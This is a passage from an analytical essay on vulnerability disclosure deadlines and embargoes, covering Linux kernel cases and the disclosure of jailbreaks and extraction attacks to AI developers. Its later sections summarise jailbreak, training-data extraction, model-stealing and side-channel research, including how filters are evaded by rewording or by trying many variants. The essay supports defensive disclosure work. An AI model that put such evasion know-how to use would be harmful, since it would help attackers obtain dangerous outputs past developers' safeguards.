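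Silvanovich lets developers decide that order and accepts that they will base it on severity. Project Zero can use a single deadline partly because it reports only serious flaws. Anthropic also reports minor ones, so treating all its reports as urgent would waste more of the maintainers' time.

But setting different deadlines by severity also gives the reporter and the maintainer a reason to argue about severity. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a high-severity flaw as medium gains 15 days. Evidence of active attacks overrides the rating.

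Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports on a public dashboard, which shows that Claude and outside security firms gave the same rating to 88.0% of the 1,868 findings they both rated. The dashboard's counts put 95 findings, or about one in 20, on opposite sides of the line between high and medium, where the choice of rater would change the deadline. That rate of dispute is tolerable, but it leaves out the maintainers, who have to write the repair. Anthropic notes that one maintainer may rate as low what another rates as critical.

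### Does a pause after the patch still protect anyone?

If a developer releases a fix for a serious flaw on day 29, Project Zero would publish the details the next day under Full 30, while Anthropic would normally wait until day 59. Although the two policies have the same headline figure, users would have one day to install the fix before publication under the first and normally 30 days under the second.

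Project Zero assumes attacks begin as soon as a patch is released, so it thinks the extra month gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still wants to give users time, though it has cut its own pause from 45 days to 30. Google's teams also differ in their approach. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its products, will automatically publish its best-paid reports, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

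A month's delay in publishing the explanation may stop attackers who can only follow instructions until most users are safe, but it won't stop those who can compare the old code with the new, perhaps with a language model's help. If language models let unskilled attackers make that comparison too, fewer attackers will need the explanation, and most of the case for the delay will disappear.

When Willis introduced the pause in 2021, he admitted that it would also make it harder for defenders to judge the risk, test whether a fix works, look for related flaws and write rules to detect attacks. Those who favour a pause have to show that it stops enough attackers to outweigh this harm.

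Open-source software makes the choice especially awkward. Anyone can read the fix, which supports Project Zero's argument. But other companies build the same code into their products and must release their own updates, so some users will wait much longer than 30 days. Even a quick fix doesn't promptly protect customers who install updates only once a month. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys said that monthly patching is now slower than disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

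### Anthropic's ledger

A finder can usually miss its own deadline unnoticed, because outsiders don't know the finding exists. Project Zero's early notices make a missed deadline visible, but they also name the product. Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger that uses hash commitments to reveal less.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512, whose output is 128 characters long in its usual written form. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to write two texts that give the same string. The ledger uses these properties as follows:

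1. Anthropic writes down the details of a finding and computes their hash.
2. It publishes the hash and a commitment date, and nothing else.
3. After sending the report to the maintainer, it adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings.
4. When the disclosure period ends, it reveals the project and the type of flaw and publishes the details.
5. Anyone can then hash the published details and check that the result matches the string from step 2.

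If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay on the page with a note. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

A match in step 5 proves that Anthropic had exactly this text by the time the hash became public. The company cannot have improved the report after seeing the maintainer's fix, or copied it from somebody who published later. The commitment date is weaker evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic can rely instead on the oldest copy of the page that an outsider saved.

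The hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real, that Anthropic was the first to find it, or when the maintainer received the report. A company could commit to 100 doubtful findings and reveal only the 10 that turned out well, although the other 90 entries would remain visible. A ledger also can't show that it contains everything the company has found.

Secrecy before step 4 depends on the text being hard to guess. If the text were a single line naming a product and a common type of flaw, an attacker could hash thousands of such lines and look for a match. A detailed report is very hard to guess word for word. If the statement is short, the finder can add a long random string to it before hashing and later publish both together.

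### Findings past the deadline

Outsiders could soon use the ledger to count overdue findings. In June 2026, nearly three weeks after it opened, Garrity wrote in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, for the security company VulnCheck, that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still unpublished. Another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days. He had seen no additions to the published findings since the launch. The ledger also lacked a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had already publicised, though that flaw was on the dashboard by November.

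Garrity also objected to the policy's wording. In one place, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or once there was a patch, whichever came first. In another, it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are compatible if the company publishes a short notice first and the full explanation later. The new policy has the same structure with shorter periods, so a maintainer may still be unsure what Anthropic will publish on which day.

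On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the 90-day limit without publication. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it would publish the reports on the dashboard. It did not say how many reports were overdue, or announce anything about overdue reports of lower severity. Zorz observed that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the one Anthropic was about to adopt.

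A fixed deadline is supposed to rule out extensions justified one flaw at a time. The extra time is easy to defend for any single flaw, because many of these projects depend on volunteers and publishing a serious flaw with no fix could hurt many bystanders. But maintainers have now seen one deadline pass without consequence, and some may expect the next to pass as well. If Anthropic publishes on time after the 30 days, it will repair much of the damage to its credibility.

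A disclosure deadline also starts only when a flaw is reported. Garrity counted 1,596 reports to maintainers from 23,019 possible flaws, which left about 21,400 unreported. By 2 November Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports, but the number of possible flaws had grown to 37,966, so about 32,900 were unreported. Some of these will turn out to be mistakes, but the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to process them.

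If other people's models are likely to find the same flaws, users are also at risk from those still waiting in Anthropic's queue, which no maintainer has started to fix. Sending all the reports at once would not help much, since maintainers could not repair so many flaws in 30 days. For a flaw that waits six months in the queue, the new policy shortens the total period of secrecy from about nine months to seven.

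## The case for secrecy until a fix is ready

A fixed deadline works badly when the developer can't meet it, however hard it tries. If the flaw is in a processor, a full repair may need a new chip. If it is in an internet standard, a company that changes its products alone may leave them unable to communicate with everyone else's. And if dozens of firms build the faulty component into their products, each has to test and release an update. Even Project Zero allows rare extensions for hardware, and Anthropic has a separate timeline for changes to standards. Developers who favour secrecy until a fix is ready think outsiders can't judge in advance how long a safe repair will take.

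Microsoft made this argument in January 2015, when Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix. Chris Betz of Microsoft's Security Response Center had asked Google to wait, and complained that publishing anyway felt like a "gotcha" at customers' expense. Google could answer that Microsoft had known about the flaw for 90 days. Google added a 14-day grace period the next month, but its Project Zero team has now abolished it, so the same dispute could happen again.

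In the earlier example, a missed 13-week deadline raised the damage from 60 units to 196. A deadline that the developer is certain to miss can only add to the damage, unless publication helps users protect themselves without a fix.

A shortage of people can delay a repair. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's weekly bulletin, reports that Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

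OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to strict publication timelines for flaws the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI usually publishes only with the developer's explicit consent. But it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the developer can't be reached or has not acted with appropriate diligence, or if the law or the public interest requires it. It may also inform a body such as CISA instead of the public. These exceptions are meant to deal with developers who stall, but OpenAI alone decides what counts as diligence. A slow developer doesn't know when OpenAI will publish, so the threat of publication puts less pressure on it than a fixed deadline would.

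Without a set disclosure date, secrecy until a fix is ready can also become permanent. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands advised software makers to drop contract terms that stop researchers from ever disclosing a flaw, *Policy Pulse* reported. Some AI bounty programmes have similar terms.

### How an embargo among many parties works

The finder normally contacts the maker of the faulty component first, because the maker can confirm the flaw and design the repair. The maker or a coordinator then tells the companies that use the component in their products. Large operators may hear next if they can protect many people at once, as hosting companies did for React. Before the public learns of the flaw, all these parties agree on a time to release their updates, so that the first release doesn't expose the others' customers.

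Linux has unusually formal arrangements for embargoes. One community develops the kernel, the core of the operating system, and distributors such as Red Hat, Debian and Ubuntu package it for users. Distributors share a private mailing list, linux-distros, with a maximum embargo of 14 days. Under its rules, which Emily Shepherd (2026) quoted on oss-security, a public list on open-source security, members may not even hint at what they learn to anyone who does not need to know. They may use the information only to prepare fixes for their users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect their own most essential systems with changes that reveal as little as possible. Without that limit on use, a distributor could quietly protect itself while its customers remained exposed.

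The embargo ends on the agreed date, or earlier if the reporter allows it or someone else publishes nearly all of the information. The parties can agree on other reasons to end it, such as evidence of attacks.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need and discarding the unwanted results. In 2017 researchers found that this discarded work leaves traces, which one program can use to read data belonging to another. Two such flaws were Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel chips, and Spectre, which affected nearly all modern processors. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Google's 90-day disclosure deadline would have fallen on 30 August, but Google extended it to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January.

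Each company could fix only part of the problem. Intel wrote new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers changed how their operating systems separate one program's memory from another's. Browser makers made it harder for web pages to measure the tiny time differences that reveal the traces, and cloud companies had to restart their customers' machines. These changes did not completely remove Spectre from existing chips.

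The Linux developers had to work in public. On 31 October 2017 they posted an early version of their memory change, presenting it as protection against a milder, known attack. Outsiders noticed that they were rushing to adopt a change that would slow computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a patch why his company's chips did not need it, which revealed much of how the flaw worked. The Register reported on the flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned and 216 days after Horn's report.

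There is no public evidence that attackers used Meltdown or Spectre during those 216 days, although such attacks leave few traces. Secrecy therefore probably protected users for most of the time developers needed. It was still risky, because other researchers were independently finding the same flaws. Two other groups found Meltdown during 2017, and others found Spectre.

The fix was still faulty after seven months. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing some of its new microcode because it was causing unexpected restarts. The work may have needed more time, and critics may be right that more testers would have found the fault sooner, but a version rushed out in August would probably have been worse.

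The embargo also favoured large companies. Intel told major customers, which The Wall Street Journal reported included Lenovo and Alibaba, but didn't tell the US government until after the news broke. It later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. The developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, heard in late December, and many smaller cloud companies learned from the press.

### Why wider embargoes leak

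If each of *n* parties leaks independently with probability *p*, all of them keep the secret with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Parties told | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 18.1% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 33.0% |

The chance of a leak also grows with the length of the embargo. If each party has a 1% chance of leaking the secret each month, a one-month embargo with 50 parties is as risky as a five-month embargo with ten. Extending the embargo with 50 parties to three months raises the chance of a leak to 78%.

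The same reasoning suggests whom to leave out. Suppose a leak exposes everyone, while a successful embargo protects the users of every party that was in on it. If the parties already told serve a share *V* of all users, telling another party that serves a share *v* increases the expected number of protected users only if:

*v* > *V* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If the parties already told cover 80% of users and each party has a 1% risk of leaking, telling another distributor is worthwhile only if it serves more than about 0.8% of users. That would include a distributor with 5% of users but exclude one with 0.5%. This is a reason to leave out small distributors, although their users will not think it fair.

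Real leaks are not independent. Parties may copy the same careless notice or, as with Meltdown, depend on a repair that everyone can read.

### Copy Fail: a fix without a warning

Copy Fail was a flaw in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The security company Theori found it with help from its AI tool, Xint Code. The dates below come from Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026) and from oss-security messages by Sam James (2026), a developer at the distributor Gentoo, and Solar Designer (2026), who helps run the security lists.

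| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could know about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw | Kernel security team |
| 27 March | A message on a public kernel list mentions the type of exposure | Attentive readers of the list |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main version of the kernel | Anyone who can interpret the change |
| 25 April | Kernel developers give the flaw a severity score | Distributors, if they pick it out from the others |
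| 29 April | Theori publishes an explanation and a working exploit | Everyone |

On 29 April James pointed out that the fix had reached recent kernels but none before 6.18. Many distributors stay on older versions for years, so they still had to adapt the fix. CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws two days later, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

Theori's Brian Pak said the company had given the kernel team a working exploit and only later learned that such details do not automatically reach distributors. Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that the security team's role ends when a fix enters the main kernel, and that the team makes no announcements to anyone. He had also suggested that distributors should have noticed the severity score of 7.8, a remark he later called snarky. Solar Designer counted 168 flaws that the kernel developers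 had scored between 7.1 and 9.8 on the same Saturday.

Solar Designer asked the team to warn linux-distros directly about such flaws, perhaps a week before publication. Greg KH refused, writing that if the team told anybody ahead of time, it would have to tell everyone about everything. He added that giving no advance notice was the only policy that legal and government agencies had accepted.

Theori could have warned the distributors itself. But the kernel's documentation discourages reporters from contacting the linux-distros list, and Greg KH confirmed that this was intentional, because he thought the list caused more problems than it was worth. Qualys, another security company, had found the list's testing useful, but announced in March that it would stop using the list for kernel flaws because the kernel developers' rules and the list's had become too hard to reconcile.

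Copy Fail was therefore hardly embargoed. The fix was public for 28 days, but the people who had to deliver it to users did not know it was urgent. A private warning might have helped but would not have guaranteed action. A reporter had brought another kernel flaw to linux-distros on 18 March, but according to a message quoted by James, no one followed through, including two distributors that had volunteered to help.

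### Dirty Frag: an embargo that lasted hours

Copy Fail prompted Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws. He found two, known together as Dirty Frag, which also gave an ordinary user full control. He reported them privately to the kernel developers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public development list, according to Help Net Security. On 7 May he gave the details and an exploit to linux-distros, under an embargo until 12 May. *About Elevation of Privilege vulnerability* describes an agreement that Kim would publish too if a third party published the exploit first.

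The same day, somebody else published details and an exploit for one of the flaws, and Kim released everything after the distributors agreed. On 8 May Greg KH wrote that the latest stable kernels contained a fix for the first flaw, but no released kernel had one for the second. Distributors were still preparing updates. Users could disable the affected parts of the kernel, but would lose any service that needed them.

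The Decoder attributed the early publication to independent discovery, but the author of at least one exploit, SiCk (2026), wrote on the mailing list in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he had worked from the public fix without knowing about the embargo. He apologised to Kim. James welcomed the correction because some people had assumed that an insider leaked the flaw. If SiCk is right, perfect secrecy among the members of linux-distros would not have prevented his exploit.

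Microsoft's evidence of attacks was also weaker than The Decoder suggested. The company reported limited activity that might indicate the use of either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

Kim's embargo covered the explanation and the exploit, but not the fix. To keep all three secret, the kernel developers would have had to work on the fix privately. Greg KH argues that limiting such work to a tiny group makes it slower and leaves users less secure.

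### Governments join the circle

The people running an embargo can't always choose whom to tell. Since September 2021, China has required suppliers of network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days. The rule also restricts publication before a fix and forbids sharing unpublished details with foreigners other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The company had told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, a widely used piece of software, about a severe flaw one of its engineers had found, but had not promptly told the ministry.

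The ministry shares reports with other Chinese agencies, and critics fear that state hackers can use a flaw before the vendor fixes it. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in zero-day attacks from China. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, since outsiders cannot see which reports reach the hackers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower trigger. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally informs its counterparts in other affected countries, but can delay doing so for security reasons.

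If each party to an embargo independently has a 1% risk of leaking, adding 28 official recipients to a ten-party embargo raises the chance of a leak from 9.6% to 32%. Dozens of security experts warned in October 2023 that a government store of unrepaired flaws would attract spies. On the other hand, the Act covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so there is less secrecy to lose, and governments may be able to warn other potential victims. An early warning to officials can also leave out the technical details.

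Greg KH expected the Act to eventually give distributors a feed of security fixes. Such a feed would go well beyond the 24-hour duty, which doesn't cover flaws that nobody is exploiting and, in most cases, doesn't cover a flaw like Copy Fail before it is published.

### Can an embargo survive language models?

The day before Theori published Copy Fail, Jeremy Stanley (2026) started a discussion on oss-security called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley handles security reports for OpenStack, software for running clouds, and researchers using language models were flooding him with reports. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws and to stop embargoing them. He also suspected that AI companies train on what people type, so a maintainer who asked a model for help with an embargoed fix might expose it to later users.

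Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat replied that independent groups using language models were already reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. These duplicate reports come from people who disclose what they find, so they don't show how many attackers know about the flaws. But they make it unsafe to assume that only one person has found a given flaw.

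The kernel developer Willy Tarreau (2026) concluded that embargoes now work against security. He merges and releases fixes quickly, leaving revealing details out of their descriptions. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides important fixes from distributors, as had just happened with Copy Fail.

In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, proposed making public any security bug found by AI. The Linux kernel documentation now tells people who find a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. The stated reason is that several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. Torvalds also complained that duplicate reports had made the private security list almost unmanageable, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). On a public list, the second finder could see the first one's report.

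Private work is also slower, as Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) reminded the list. If developers need one week to fix a flaw openly but three weeks under an embargo, then by the earlier formula secrecy reduces damage only if fewer than a third of the attackers already know about the flaw.

One reporter, posting as ROI AI (2026), disagreed. He had sent OpenStack a dozen reports, and nobody had told him that any was a duplicate. When OpenStack made a serious one public, he wrote that he would not have reported it had he known this would happen. Bachmeyer suspected him of advertising an AI product, but his objection is valid whatever his motive. If openness discourages people from reporting flaws, developers will not know what to fix.

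Bagnall also saw a reason to keep coordinating fixes, even if disclosure is not coordinated. Language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so the first distributor to release a patch may endanger the other distributors' customers. That favours a few days of secrecy in which all of them prepare to release together, much like the week Solar Designer requested. A processor flaw like Spectre would still take many months to repair. If researchers with language models kept finding it independently, users might have only partial protections while attackers already knew the details.

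## Telling AI developers about jailbreaks before publishing

AI researchers have adopted the software custom of reporting flaws privately before publishing, often with the same 90-day wait. An embargo on a jailbreak should be easier to keep than one on a Linux flaw, because a developer that runs its own model has no distributors to warn and no patch gap to wait out. However, models are harder to repair than most software, one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and some companies have no proper way to receive reports.

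### Five notices and what followed

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed how to generate jailbreaks automatically, and that those developed on small open-weight models often worked on commercial ones. The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing in July 2023. The paper does not say when they did this or what the companies changed, though the researchers expected their printed examples to stop working. They left the complete jailbreaks out of the paper but released the code that produced them, arguing that any dedicated team could have discovered the technique and that other jailbreaks were already circulating. Developers could therefore block the examples, but anyone with the code could make new ones.

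In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported a privacy flaw that let them get ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, which its safeguards normally prevented. According to the team's post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one member noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, and by 31 July the team understood what the text was. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. In early August, before the embargo began, other people independently found the same behaviour and at least one posted about it, but they did not realise that the output was training data.

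OpenAI's change seems to have worked on its own service. For 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, a reporter tried the attack and got a refusal. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test that found no leak through OpenAI's API. A copy of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud still produced random text, but the reporter could not confirm that it was training data.

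In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of the secret internal structure of commercial models. According to the team's 2024 post of the same name, they had the idea in 2020 and saw a practical use for it in October 2023. That December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked there. After 90 days Google restricted its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out later that month. OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance and confirmed the results. The researchers then deleted the data, and they never published the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models they had measured.

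*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side channel, a flaw that leaks information through a by-product of how a service runs. The researchers told 28 providers about it in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. Four named companies had put defences in place by October. Others declined to do so, and several never answered despite reminders.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. The research team reported it to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, when they also told OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report to the responsible teams. Anthropic sent no meaningful feedback, so the research team looked up individual Anthropic researchers' e-mail addresses on published papers.

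| Finding | Developers told | Published | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues: jailbreaks that transfer between models | Before publication | July 2023 | Examples expected to stop working |
| Nasr and colleagues: training data | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | OpenAI blocked the reported attack |
| Carlini and colleagues: model structure | December 2023 | March 2024 | Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces |
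| *Whisper Leak*: side channel | June 2025 | November 2025 | Defences at OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft |
| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks*: jailbreak | April and 20 May 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI passed it on; no meaningful feedback from Anthropic |

The documented repairs all concern leaks, which hurt the developer or its customers. Much less is on record about the two sets of jailbreaks, whose victims may be people unconnected to the developer. Five cases are too few to show that developers care less about those people, and leaks may be easier to stop. The researchers' contacts probably mattered too. Many members of the Nasr and Carlini teams worked at Google DeepMind, and one of Carlini's co-authors worked at OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found they needed personal contacts, which most outside researchers don't have, to get attention for their own reports.

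### How much researchers hold back

*ADVERSA* (2026) withheld the exact prompts behind its successful jailbreaks in case they helped attackers, but didn't report the jailbreaks to any developer because they relied on well-known approaches. If the prompts were useful enough to attackers to withhold, they would probably also have helped developers test their filters, and sending them would have taken little effort.

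*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) came out in June, after its researchers told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic about the attack on 21 January. They described the disclosure process as still under way when they submitted the paper, but they nevertheless offered other researchers a database of attack features and prompt templates. The database was meant to help defenders study what gets past current filters, though attackers can study it too.

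Researchers can compromise by sharing different amounts of detail with different people. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) publishes cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results, but only affected developers and peer reviewers may see the full transcripts and learn which company's model produced which result. Developers can then reproduce the flaw and reviewers can check the claim, but everyone else has to rely on the reviewers.

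Researchers can also publish in stages. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) covers flaws in systems through which AI agents make payments. The researchers notified three organisations on 6 July 2026 and published the paper that month without the exploits or the exact places in the code. They planned to release the rest on 4 October, 90 days after the notification. Google's programme for open-source flaws declined their reports, and two of the organisations had not answered when the paper appeared. A general account can be useful during an embargo because users learn to be careful, but attackers also learn where to look. These flaws were in code, so an attacker who knew the product and the type of flaw would have a good start on finding them.

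### What counts as a fix

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can train the model to refuse, add a filter that checks requests or answers, or block accounts that use the jailbreak. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* explains why such measures are often incomplete. OpenAI could stop the reported attack with a filter or more training, but the model would still have memorised some of its training text, and a different attack might extract it. The researchers call this patching an exploit without fixing the vulnerability.

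A jailbreak works because the model has dangerous knowledge and its training to refuse doesn't cover every way of asking for it. More training can cover more of them. Zou and colleagues noted that training on attacks was the best known method for making machine-learning systems robust, but that it had made older systems worse at their ordinary work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and are either expensive or make the system perform much worse.

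Filters are quicker to add because the developer can leave the model as it is, but they can leave some routes to the model unprotected. In 2023, Zou and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic's chat website had a filter that its API lacked, and rewording a prompt seemed to get past the filter even on the website. The leak that The Decoder suspected on Azure may have had a similar cause. This is why developers told Longpre and colleagues that a useful report must specify the model version and how the reporter accessed it, which most reporting forms don't ask for.

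Suppose a filter catches 95% of the variants of a jailbreak. If an attacker tries 20 variants, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If the developer blocks an account after five caught attempts, this falls to 1 − 0.95^5, or 23% for each account. Blocking accounts therefore makes an imperfect filter much more effective, at least until the attacker opens new ones. A stricter filter would also help, but it would refuse more legitimate requests. A service that wrongly refuses one in a thousand of its 100 million daily requests already makes 100,000 such errors a day.

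Attackers choose variants deliberately, and one who finds a variant that works can share it, so the developer needs to block related jailbreaks as well as the reported one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to rapid-response methods that let defenders block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These methods make a private report more valuable, particularly if the researcher includes several variants and explains how to produce others. But a filter trained on one class may do nothing against a jailbreak that works differently, so rapid response patches exploits quickly without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

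Blocking accounts can also shut out researchers who report jailbreaks in good faith, because asking a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's terms of use, whatever the purpose. A researcher who loses access can't check whether the fix works.

### One jailbreak, several developers

For some flaws, each fix helps on its own. When Mistral added a defence against *Whisper Leak*, its customers became safer even though other providers had done nothing. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it. Suppose five developers' models are equally capable, the same jailbreak works on all of them, and each developer has an independent 80% chance of blocking it. The chance that all five block it is 0.8^5, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that the attacker can use a model that is still vulnerable.

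If one of the five is an open-weight model, the chance falls to zero, because people can keep using old copies. Nasr and colleagues sent drafts to the makers of all the open models they studied. This was courteous and may have improved later models, but it couldn't change the copies already downloaded. Repairing the other models is still worthwhile when the open model is less capable, because the attacker then gets worse help.

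People who report a jailbreak usually have to tell each company themselves. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic asks for a separate report to every affected organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also arranged an agreement that lets Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members share information about jailbreaks. The companies do not publish how much they use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although private exchanges would be hard for outsiders to see. The Forum also can't warn everyone who runs a downloaded model.

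### Where a report can go

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws. Policies that addressed particular flaws accepted reports of jailbreaks 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model, and 90% for model theft, which costs the developer money.

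The largest developers set quite different terms. The table lists the terms for OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the two Anthropic jailbreak programmes as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026. The terms for Anthropic's general bug bounty come from the policy it posted on 7 May 2026.

| Programme | Who can report a jailbreak | Terms on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement for all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
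| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Consent needed, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid | No non-disclosure agreement; publication once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | Jailbreaks excluded; separate e-mail address | For accepted flaws, only after Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Google | Jailbreaks excluded; report buttons in the product | None stated for the buttons |
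| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks excluded; safety e-mail address | None stated for the address |

Google's exclusion is narrower than the table suggests. According to Longpre and colleagues, its reward programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. So a jailbreak that makes a model reveal another user's data might qualify, but one that produces weapon instructions would not.

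Finding the right address can be difficult even at a company that wants reports. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy directs jailbreak reports to its user-safety address, but its May 2026 bounty policy gives a different one. The *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* researchers used the user-safety address and wrote to it again 13 days after the bounty policy appeared. They concluded that there was no other way to report a jailbreak, but they may have written to the wrong address.

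Anthropic is also more lenient with itself than with other software makers. When its models find a flaw in someone else's code, it plans to publish after 30 or 45 days, with limited extensions. A person who finds a flaw in Anthropic's systems must wait for written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for the company to give it, so a researcher who never hears back has no date to rely on. Anthropic says it fully supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, and it may well act that way in practice.

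Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme is much more open than its weapons bounty. Participants may report the same jailbreak to other developers and can publish once they have agreed on the timing. Anthropic started the programme after the US government suspended access to Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains the difference. The danger of the information may also explain some of it, because a new chemical weapon is harder to defend against than a cyberattack.

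### Why developers want confidentiality

Attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, which is the obvious reason to tell the developer first. This is a realistic worry, since the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. A developer also has good reason to keep some material confidential after the fix. If a jailbreak made a model write accurate instructions for a weapon, those instructions will still work. And if the fix covers only some variants of the jailbreak, the original prompt may help attackers find one that it missed.

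Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but object that the present ones also cover everything else and have no end date. A participant can't describe the finding in general terms or inform a government. It is also unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness.

These terms may also put off capable researchers. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the enforced silence and to having no appeal if OpenAI rejected a submission. Their comments don't show how many people stayed away. Anthropic has written that without a legitimate and well-paid channel, a malicious researcher may have reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

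Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason developers don't answer reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of a model's risks might later help victims prove negligence, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report. This motive is plausible, but an overworked safety team would also leave e-mails unanswered.

Google objects for a different reason. It does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that rapid-response methods don't need that long. Both can be right, because a developer may need years to repair the underlying vulnerability but can block exploits sooner, provided it learns which ones to block.

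Google's reporting tools aren't well suited to reporting jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but they could not explain the jailbreak that had produced it, and they got no assurance that anyone would act. The *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* researchers did manage to include details and screenshots, but a researcher reporting a universal jailbreak still needs different treatment from a user flagging a single answer.

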